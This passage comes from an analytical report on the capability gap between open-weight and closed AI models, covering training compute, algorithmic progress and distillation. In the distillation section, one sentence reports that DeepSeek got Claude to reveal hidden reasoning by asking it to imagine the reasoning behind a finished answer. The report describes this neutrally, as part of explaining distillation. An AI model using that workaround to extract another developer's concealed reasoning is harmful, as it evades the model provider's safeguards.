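Open developers have since started to scale up again. DeepSeek's V4 Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), while Kimi K2 activates 32 billion. Epoch AI estimates that training V4 Pro took $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than double the compute used for V3.2.

Kimi K3 is larger again. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 104 billion active parameters, and neither its abstract nor Moonshot's launch announcement gives a token count. Two earlier Moonshot models suggest a plausible range. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's compute estimate for K2.5 implies about 30 trillion in total. If K3 falls between them, its pre-training took between

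$$6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.55 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

and about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. K3 would have needed some 61 trillion tokens to match Llama 3.1 405B. So the largest open-weight model of July 2026 probably still took less pre-training compute than Meta's model from two years earlier.

Since DeepSeek-R1, the training compute of leading open models has grown between 1.8-fold and 2.8-fold a year, with most of that growth in 2026. It is unclear whether $R$ rose or fell over the same months, because that also depends on closed models' compute, and Epoch AI's May table gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or the other closed leaders of 2026.

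There are only rumours about the size of closed models. The blogger scaling01 reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 may have about three trillion parameters, similar to K3, and that Claude Mythos Preview may have ten trillion. The blogger concludes that Chinese developers may have caught up with the previous generation of models just as American developers moved on to the next. That is plausible, but total parameters are a poor guide to compute, as Llama and Kimi K2 show.

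### How much capability the extra compute buys

Ho and colleagues' estimate of the return on compute implies that a tenfold rise in training compute adds about 9 points on the ECI. This conversion uses GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are 1.05 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale and 24 points apart on the ECI. If $R$ doubled from 10 to 20, the score gap would grow by a little under 3 points and, on the earlier growth assumptions, the lag would grow by about three months.

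The frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year. If a closed developer quadrupled its training compute every year, the added compute would account for about 5 of those points, and methods and data would have to supply the other 9. On this estimate, more compute still improves capability, but a developer needs a very large compute advantage to get a visible lead from it. The estimate comes from pre-training runs of Llama models, though, and may not describe what developers gain from compute now.

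Moonshot believes that pre-training compute still matters. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argued in the introduction to its K3 report that open developers had improved reinforcement learning and inference quickly while most of their models stayed near a trillion parameters. Moonshot reasoned that if everyone applied better post-training to models of the same size, open models would converge and fall further behind the strongest closed ones. This is much the same argument made by those who expect closed models to pull away, and Moonshot, an open developer, trained a much larger model to avoid that outcome.

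Moonshot claimed in its launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) that better architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. Combined with the estimated growth in pre-training compute, this would give K3 between 8 and 16 times K2's effective compute after one year. The frontier's effective compute grew 15-fold a year in the earlier worked example, so K3 would have kept pace at the top of the range, while Moonshot would have fallen nearly three months further behind over the year at the bottom.

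In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert estimated that K3 had narrowed the gap from a debated six to nine months to something like three to five, because Moonshot had scaled up known methods well. But thezvi pointed out that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. On that view, Moonshot needed a model with more than three times K2's active parameters to stay on the line. I find this reading more convincing because it is based on a broad index instead of the coding and agent tests on which K3 did best.

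Developers can also improve models without making them larger. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a base model with far fewer active parameters performed on par with V4 Pro's in DeepSeek's own tests, partly because of better training data. Closed developers can make the same kind of improvement, so it narrows the gap only if open developers gain more from it.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

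Reinforcement learning may make a compute lead more valuable, because the compute needed to learn from each attempt at a task grows with the length of the task. In pre-training, a model learns from each token of text immediately, whereas in reinforcement learning it first has to attempt a task, perhaps for hours, and a long attempt may show little more than that it failed.

Long tasks quickly use up compute. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines in which the model can work, across Kimi K3's training and evaluation. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If each sandbox hosted one attempt of 100,000 tokens, generating them all would have taken about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, around a tenth of the lower estimate for K3's pre-training. At a million tokens per attempt, it would have taken about as much as that entire estimate. Moonshot's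 real token counts may be quite different.

Developers also use their chips less efficiently during reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume that a developer gets 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed in pre-training, but less in reinforcement learning because the model spends so much time generating text. Expensive attempts and inefficient chip use both make this stage harder for a developer with a small budget.

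Reinforcement learning can produce new training data where good human text is scarce, and small gains in reliability on each step can greatly increase the length of tasks a model can complete. Both are good reasons to expect higher returns to compute than Ho and colleagues measured in Llama models, but nobody has yet published an equivalent estimate for reinforcement learning on long tasks. K3 also shows that an open developer can run such training on a large scale.

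### Why experiments take most research compute

A leading closed lab can use its extra compute for experiments, final training runs or serving customers, and final runs get the smallest share. If an H100 reaches 30% of its theoretical speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done all the arithmetic for GPT-5's training in about a day and a half. In practice, the chips are spread over many sites and are also used for other work. Still, OpenAI clearly chooses the size of its final training runs and could make them much larger without buying more chips.

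OpenAI uses most of its research compute to decide what to put in the final training run. A new method may work in a small model and fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes. They also have to test combinations of methods and rerun failed jobs. A mistake in a final training run costs far more than the experiment that would have caught it.

Experiments to develop new training methods are taking more compute. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A developer whose research compute also doubles in a year can run about as many such experiments as before, while one whose research compute quadruples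 can run about twice as many.

A follower should need fewer experiments than the leader because it can see what worked, so final runs should take up a larger share of its research compute. Denain and Wu compared this share at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's was more than twice OpenAI's, but it falls to about Z.ai's level when a video model is excluded. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but the evidence that followers save much on experiments is weak.

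The same figures give another estimate of the compute lead. OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was 35 times the $141 million MiniMax spent and 23 times the $216 million Z.ai spent over twelve-month periods that ended in 2025. For final runs alone, the ratios fall to about 15 and 18. OpenAI's budget grew quickly during 2025, so ratios for the same months would be higher. Either way, the ratios suggest that $R$ understates the closed leaders' advantage in finding better methods, which may matter more in the long run than the size of any one model.

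### Research or customers

Leading closed labs use a growing share of their compute to serve customers. Research and development accounted for about 70% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If $50 billion is triple OpenAI's 2025 compute budget, that budget was about $17 billion. On that estimate, R&D compute spending rose from $5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion in 2025, or about 1.7-fold, while total compute spending grew about 2.4-fold.

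Anthropic's filing is less direct evidence of the same trend. Its revenue grew 14-fold in a year while its compute costs grew less than fourfold, so serving customers probably took a larger share of its chips. Treating growth in total budgets as growth in research compute would therefore overestimate how fast the leading closed labs are extending their lead.

But revenue from customers also funds research. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. An open developer earns less from a model that other companies can host themselves, which makes it harder to pay for the next one. I therefore expect the growth in serving customers to slow the closed leaders' research in the short run but help it over several years.

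### AI systems that do AI research

The gap could also widen even if the compute ratio $R$ stays at 10. A developer with the best models and ten times the chips can run more and better AI researchers than its rivals. If those researchers find improvements faster, the developer's next models will be even better at research, and its lead will grow.

The lag formula gives an idea of the size. Suppose both sides increase training compute fivefold a year, but the leader's algorithms improve fourfold a year and the open developer's threefold. The lag then grows by

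$$1 - \frac{\ln 15}{\ln 20} \approx 0.10 \text{ years}$$

each year, or a little over a month. To add half a year to the lag every year, the leader's algorithms would have to improve about 45-fold a year while everyone else's improved threefold. Only the improvements that the leader keeps to itself count, since the others soon help both sides.

By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A prospectus is meant to attract investors, so this is better evidence of what Anthropic intends than of what its models can do.

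Among open developers, Moonshot has similarly reported that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, and faster ones let a developer run more experiments on the same hardware. In Moonshot's tests, K3 was competitive with Claude Fable 5 at this work. scaling01, who is otherwise sceptical about K3, also places both models at the frontier on a kernel benchmark. So for kernel optimisation, the part of AI research where open developers have reported results, they had a tool about as good as the closed leaders' released models.

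Faster kernels don't speed up research by the same factor, however. K3 cut the running time of one of DeepSeek's attention kernels by 55%. If that kernel took up a fifth of the total computing time, the whole job would run only about 12% faster. Large numbers of AI researchers would face a similar limit, because they'd run on the same chips as their experiments, and more ideas help only if there is compute to test them. This limit weakens the feedback for every developer, but more so for those with few chips.

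Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, thought the gains from AI in research were then "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" but expected that to change within a few years. Anthropic's plans and Moonshot's kernel work are both consistent with his view. Feedback from AI into research could become the strongest reason for the gap to widen, but it can't explain much of what anyone has measured so far.

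### Why the lag has grown less than spending

Ho judged that a tenfold compute disadvantage is too large for open developers to make up fully through efficiency, though he thought training on closed models' outputs could narrow it several-fold. He weakly guessed that the compute gap had changed little over time and that the capability gap had therefore stayed fairly constant. He expected the gap between the United States and China not to narrow much over the next two or three years, and he thought the American data-centre boom might widen it.

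Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, was more pessimistic, saying that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". He was talking about countries, not open and closed models, but his company releases open weights and competes with the closed leaders.

The best reply is that the lag has grown far less than spending, if at all. OpenAI's capacity rose 17-fold in two years. If $R$ had also risen 17-fold, the lag would have grown by about a year, according to the formula. The ECI data show no increase of that size, with an average score gap of 7 points in one estimate and 8 in the next.

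This reply is right about the past, but several of the reasons it has held may be temporary. OpenAI put much of its new capacity into experiments and serving customers, and could move some of it into larger training runs. Reasoning models gave open developers a large gain that they may not get again. Any acceleration would also show up late in the backward-looking lag.

The score gap should change first, and it looks larger in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on ECI in November, about 18 points above Kimi K3's preliminary score from July. The gap to the best open model is probably smaller, because Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, but K3.1 Pro would need a very strong result to bring the gap back to 8 points. There is no public estimate of Fable 5.2's training compute, so the jump could reflect a much larger training run, better methods that Anthropic has kept private, or both.

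## Algorithmic progress: whom it helps

Frontier models have improved through better methods and data as well as more compute. Better methods and data let open developers reach a given capability with less compute each year, but closed developers use better methods too, and in larger training runs. Algorithmic progress therefore narrows the gap only if open developers gain more from it than closed ones do.

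### Two developers ten times apart

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of algorithmic progress. The access effect lets smaller developers reach existing levels of capability, while the performance effect lets the largest developers reach new ones.

Suppose one developer can use $10^{26}$ FLOP for a training run and another can use $10^{25}$. Neither compute budget grows, and efficiency triples every year for both. With today's methods, a new capability would take $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so neither can train a model that has it.

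After one year, the capability takes $10^{26}$ FLOP and the larger developer reaches it. The smaller one has to wait until the requirement has fallen by another factor of ten, which takes

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}.$$

By then, methods are 30 times as efficient as at the start. The larger developer can now train models that would originally have taken $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, ten times the compute the capability originally required. If efficiency rose tenfold a year instead, the smaller developer would wait only one year, but when it reached the capability it would still have only a tenth of the larger developer's effective compute.

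The early GPT models followed this pattern. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million.

### How fast the requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It found that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores instead and found a sixfold annual fall. Two other methods they tried gave tenfold and twentyfold falls.

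The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16x to 60x a year. Anson Ho reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and offered a best guess of 10x a year.

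| Estimate | Yearly fall | Range | What it covers | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Pre-training only | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 2x to 50x | Mostly pre-training | 15 months |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | 10x | 2x to 50x | All training | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 2x to 200x for its overall guess of 20x | Cheapest model at each level, all training | 10 months |
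| MIRI, weighted mean | 60x | Same | Same | 7 months |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose their compute and few benchmarks stay useful for long. The statistical estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, acknowledged this simplification. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that it could bias the result so much that the true growth rate is only a ninth of the estimate. Because of the same assumption, the 3x figure can't be used to tell whether open or closed developers have better methods.

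MIRI's method is simpler. For each score level on the Artificial Analysis index, it picked the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists yearly falls in the compute needed that range from 2x at one level to almost 30,000x at another.

Without that 30,000x level, the headline weighted mean drops from about 57x to 25x. The line for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3, which was inefficient for its size. A commenter on the post objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the results. When MIRI's researcher left both out, the weighted mean fell only to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so the commenter withdrew the objection. The median is still the safer figure, because no single level can move it much.

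MIRI also had no good compute estimates for many closed models, a weakness that is harder to fix. The line for a capability level may therefore start with an inefficient model even though a more efficient closed model reached that level first. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Including it would make the fall in compute at that level less steep.

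Comparing two models avoids most of these statistics. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on the MMLU knowledge test. Epoch AI calculated from this that efficiency had grown between 2x and 5x a year. The result makes a rate of several times a year more believable, though one pair of models and one test can't establish the rate.

### Old levels and new ones

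MIRI's higher figures measure what it calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an already reached level of capability falls. They don't measure frontier progress, which is how much improved methods raise the best models' capability for a given amount of compute.

Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because researchers can compare the original model with later ones that needed less compute. To measure frontier progress, they would have to know how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new level, but nobody has used those methods to train a model that capable.

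The two rates can differ in either direction. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7x a year. It argued that this figure understated progress towards new capabilities, because older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to achieve them.

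With language models, catch-up has probably been faster than frontier progress. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of the model that reached it first. Epoch AI points out that such training makes known capabilities cheaper but doesn't let the developer of the strongest model reach new ones.

Data from the frontier also suggest that 60x is too fast for the leader. The best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year. How much of that came from methods depends on how much a tenfold rise in compute adds. The earlier estimate, from Llama models, was about 9 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure equivalent to 15 points. That figure comes from a comparison across many models, so it may also include some of the benefit of newer methods.

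If the leader's training compute quadruples each year, then to produce the 14 points its methods and data would have to improve about 10x a year using the lower figure, or about 2x a year using the higher one. If they had improved 60x a year, the best score would have risen by more than 20 points a year.

For open developers, the catch-up rate matters more. The earlier lag calculation assumed a compute ratio of 10 and fivefold yearly growth in compute on both sides. Under those assumptions, the lag is 10 months if the compute needed to reach an old capability level falls 3x a year, about six months if it falls 16x, and about five months if it falls 60x. Most of the lags that researchers measured in 2026 were between four and eight months, which fits the faster rates better.

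These rates already include whatever followers gain from training on stronger models' outputs, so adding a separate efficiency advantage would count that gain twice. The calculation also assumes a compute ratio of 10, which is uncertain for the closed models of 2026.

### Gains that grow with scale

This report has so far treated a better method as a fixed multiplier that saves every developer the same share of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Three of them had previously argued, in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that a compute lead matters less and less as models improve. The new results suggest that algorithmic progress favors developers with more compute.

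The researchers first took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by 7.9x compared with the older design, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate reductions. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76x. The 2024 study had estimated a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023.

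Much of the difference may come from scale. In their next experiment, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, reads text in order and carries forward a running memory. The Transformer, the basis of today's language models, lets each token draw directly on all earlier ones. The Transformer needed 7.9x less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29x less to reach a harder one that required larger models.

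Those trends, extended to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, imply a 352x compute saving from switching to Transformers. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, saves a further 3.7x, and its benefit also grows with scale. All the methods together save 3,360x, compared with only about 20x at $10^{16}$ FLOP.

Between those two points, the saving grows about 2.3-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If that held at today's scales, a developer with ten times as much compute as another would get 2.3 times as much from the same published methods, and its effective compute advantage would be 23x instead of 10x.

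The effect on the lag is smaller. When compute grows fivefold in a year, training old designs at larger sizes raises measured efficiency by 1.8x, even if nobody invents anything. This would account for most of a measured 3x a year, and a developer whose compute stayed the same would get none of that part. With the same growth assumptions as before, the lag for a compute ratio of 10 would be about 14 months instead of 10.

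The top open developers lose less from this than universities do. A group with a thousandth of the leader's compute would get only about a twelfth of the leader's saving.

The extrapolation is the weak point because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI noted that the trends had to be extended across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also excluded post-training. They are too small to support Cunningham and colleagues' claim that the paper shows "conclusively" that progress has favoured large scales.

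*Algorithmic progress in language models* had found the same effect to be negligible. It relied on published results from models that differed in many ways, and Epoch AI doubts that such data are good enough to reveal the effect. Gundlach and colleagues controlled the differences between models much better, but they tested only small models. Settling the question would require controlled experiments on larger ones.

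One of their own results is encouraging for smaller developers. They compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked most of the refinements made since 2017, and the compute saving was nearly the same at every size they tested. Open and closed developers all use Transformers now, so refinements of this kind should help both about equally.

Reinforcement learning may be different. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which better reinforcement learning methods changed how steeply performance rose with training. If that is typical, the largest developers will gain the most from the next round of improvements.

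Scale also affects which methods researchers can find. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that put too little of the compute budget into data, partly because they had derived it from small models. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla work corrected it two years later. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer with few chips has fewer chances to identify these innovations before its final training run.

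### What open models gain at fixed compute

If much of the progress depends on scale, open models trained with the same amount of compute should improve only slowly over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar prediction in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for thousands of open-weight models and estimated the highest score developers could normally reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, after any further training. Then they checked whether models from the next period exceeded that limit.

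On the four of six benchmarks that tested knowledge and reasoning, the limit hardly moved between consecutive periods up to March 2025. It kept rising in competition mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in instruction following. But most of the periods lasted only three months. Even if the compute needed for a given score fell threefold a year, it would fall by only about a quarter in three months, and a comparison between consecutive periods could easily miss a change that small.

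Further training raised scores much more in mathematics and instruction-following than on knowledge tests, because models fresh from pre-training already scored close to the limit on knowledge tests but well below it in the other two. Open developers can therefore make large gains in some fields without a larger pre-training run, though they have less to gain this way in fields that depend on broad knowledge.

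Better training data may explain why mathematics improved so much. Epoch AI argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in data. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency grew 10x a year, it would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Yet the two designs are fairly similar. Synthetic examples, purpose-built practice tasks and careful selection of web text could account for part of the gain.

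Good data can be expensive even when it saves compute. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, according to Epoch AI. A published dataset helps everyone, but closed developers can also pay for data they never share.

### DeepSeek's inventions and who uses them

Open developers have also invented efficient methods. Epoch AI gives the examples of a new form of attention and a new reinforcement learning method, both from DeepSeek.

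DeepSeek's attention method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. As a model generates text, it stores a set of numbers for every token so far, because it uses them to generate later tokens. In a long conversation, these numbers take up much of a chip's memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once. Multi-head latent attention compresses them into a much shorter list.

Memory-saving attention designs make models cheaper to run but don't necessarily make pre-training cheaper. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the training gain from an older design of this kind, multi-query attention, at 1x, meaning no gain, and the gain from the Transformer at 10x to 50x at large scale. Cheaper text generation still helps with reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts.

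The reinforcement learning method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. A common older approach trains a second network to predict how well each attempt will go, and reinforces attempts that beat the prediction. The second network is often as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

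$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely. If all four answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from them. GRPO does not need a second network, but very hard tasks may still take many attempts.

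A shortage of compute may encourage inventions like these. Epoch AI suggested that developers with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. A leading closed developer whose training runs are many times larger also loses much more when an experiment fails in the final run, so it may prefer proven methods.

Epoch AI nevertheless expected developers with more compute to innovate faster, because they can run more experiments and pay staff more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI also produced many of the field's most important advances, including the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. This record may not predict the next few years well, since the best-known advances are by definition those that have already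 worked at scale.

The stronger objection is that open developers publish their methods. A closed lab can read DeepSeek's papers, inspect its models and use the same methods in its next training run. Pilz and colleagues observed that closed developers, by contrast, had become reluctant to share even basic details. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

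An invention can still temporarily shorten an open developer's lag. Suppose it halves the compute needed for training, and closed labs take six months to adopt it. With the growth rates used earlier, the lag would shrink by about three months, then return to its previous length once the closed labs adopted the invention. To keep the lag shorter, the open developer would need another saving of the same size every six months, each one something the closed labs had not found themselves. Improvements that closed labs keep secret lengthen the lag and can offset much of what open developers gain from their own inventions.

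### Whether research itself needs more compute

Developers with few chips could still compete on methods if good researchers could substitute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no clear answer in existing research on whether they can. A 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute to investigate this, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that AI companies could test this by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

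OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai put only a small share of their research compute into final training runs, which suggests that experiments are hard to avoid. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar split for the OLMo 3 family, whose developers publish far more of their work than most. Even developers that share their methods and can learn from everyone else's apparently still have to do most of the testing.

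AI developers now also use research compute to run AI systems. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which comes to 9% more research productivity per point.

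At that rate, a closed developer 8 points ahead would be about twice as productive in research as an open one with the same staff and chips. This is probably an upper limit, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Open developers can also use some closed models for their own coding.

The same paper gives a rough estimate of how much a larger research effort improves algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency, research staff and research compute have each grown about threefold a year. If that relationship is stable, doubling the research effort eventually doubles efficiency. If two developers worked in complete isolation and one had ten times the other's research effort, its algorithms would then eventually be ten times as efficient.

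Combined with a tenfold difference in training compute, that would give the larger developer a 100x effective advantage and produce a lag of about 20 months. The true return on research may be lower, since some of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs. But even with no difference in efficiency, the predicted lag is 10 months, longer than most lags measured in 2026. Open developers must therefore be getting a good deal of their efficiency from other people's work.

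## Copying methods and training on closed models' outputs

Open developers learn from closed ones by copying the methods a leading lab used to build its model, or by training on text that the model produced. Closed labs can copy methods too, so training on a stronger model's text is more likely to give open developers a lasting one-sided gain, which is the $s$ in the lag formula.

### How methods spread

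According to Epoch AI, once one lab has made a breakthrough, others know that the idea works and put their own effort into it, an effect it compares to the four-minute mile. Researchers also change jobs, talk to each other and piece methods together from public hints.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much others can reproduce from a partial description. DeepMind presented it in late 2020 and outlined its design, but at first withheld the exact architecture and training methods. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. They published it on July 15, 2021, the same day that DeepMind published its full method. On a standard measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took $1.4 \times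 10^{21}$ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from compute rather than missing knowledge.

Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI previewed o1, using perhaps a tenth of the compute. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true delay longer. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, a closed rival copied OpenAI much faster than any open developer did.

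Even a developer that learned everything on the day of a release would still have to train a new model. If training takes three months and the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that compute nearly doubles before the new model is ready. The delay is shorter when the new method applies to post-training. DeepSeek had already pre-trained V3, so it only had to add the reasoning stage to build R1. A better pre-training method requires training a model from scratch.

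Kimi K3 fits this pattern. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that its pre-training was about eight months behind the frontier, based on how well it does mathematics without writing out its reasoning. thezvi judged its post-training to be closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation.

Closed labs also benefit from the spread of methods. Some researchers move from universities to the largest labs, just as some leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral. Epoch AI cites a study in which a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor proxy for compute efficiency, but so small an effect gives little reason to expect followers to overcome a tenfold compute disadvantage by copying methods.

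### How distillation works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" 95% and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Strictly speaking, distillation trains one model, the student, to match all of these probabilities from a stronger one, the teacher. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the information this requires, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so outsiders train on the teacher's text alone, which most people now also call distillation.

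The developer starts by choosing prompts in the field where it wants its model to improve. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert writes that this is often the hardest part and that developers usually use around a million prompts. The answers have become much longer. According to the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Stanford Alpaca, a well-known dataset from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt, because it was built to teach reasoning.

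Next, the developer sends the prompts to the stronger model and saves the answers. The written-out reasoning is the most useful part, but closed developers usually hide it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one workaround, in which DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

The developer then trains the student to predict these answers token by token, as it did with ordinary text in pre-training. Next, the developer has the improved student answer more prompts, throws away the bad answers and trains the student on the good ones.

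Reinforcement learning comes last, and the student has to learn mainly from its own attempts. Training makes the student's successful behaviour more likely, so another model's attempts are a poor substitute. A follower therefore still has to generate these attempts, which, according to Interconnects, takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

Distillation reduces the compute needed for this last stage by giving the student a better starting point. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of task once in 1,000 attempts. In 16 attempts at such a task, it has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once, and without a success it has nothing to reinforce. If training on a teacher's answers raises the student's success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%, so the student can learn from about 35 times as many tasks with the same number of attempts. The benefit is much smaller for tasks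 the student could already solve fairly often.

### How much compute it saves

The best public example comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples to pass R1's skills on to them. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples came to about four billion tokens. One pass over them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or about 1/5,000 of R1's training compute.

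| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a mathematics contest for strong school students. On MATH, even the smallest student model kept most of R1's score. On GPQA Diamond, whose questions have four options, it scored only nine percentage points above random guessing.

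Epoch AI's estimates of these models' compute savings differ just as much. To reach a given score, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and at least a hundred times less on MATH. One likely reason is that GPQA's graduate-level science questions need broad knowledge, which a few billion tokens can't supply. MATH also exaggerates the effect, because R1 scored close to the maximum and weaker models could approach its score.

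Evidence from wider sets of tests points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require recalling facts. OpenAI can also use its own models' full output probabilities, which outside developers can't access.

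Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold but less than tenfold saving on this evidence. With a compute ratio of 10 and the growth rates used earlier, a threefold saving would shorten the lag from ten months to about five, and a fivefold saving to about three. Distillation could therefore explain most of the difference between the lag that compute alone predicts and the lags that researchers have measured. However, the evidence is thin and mixes savings in tokens with savings in parameters, neither of which translates directly into compute.

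### Anthropic's accusations

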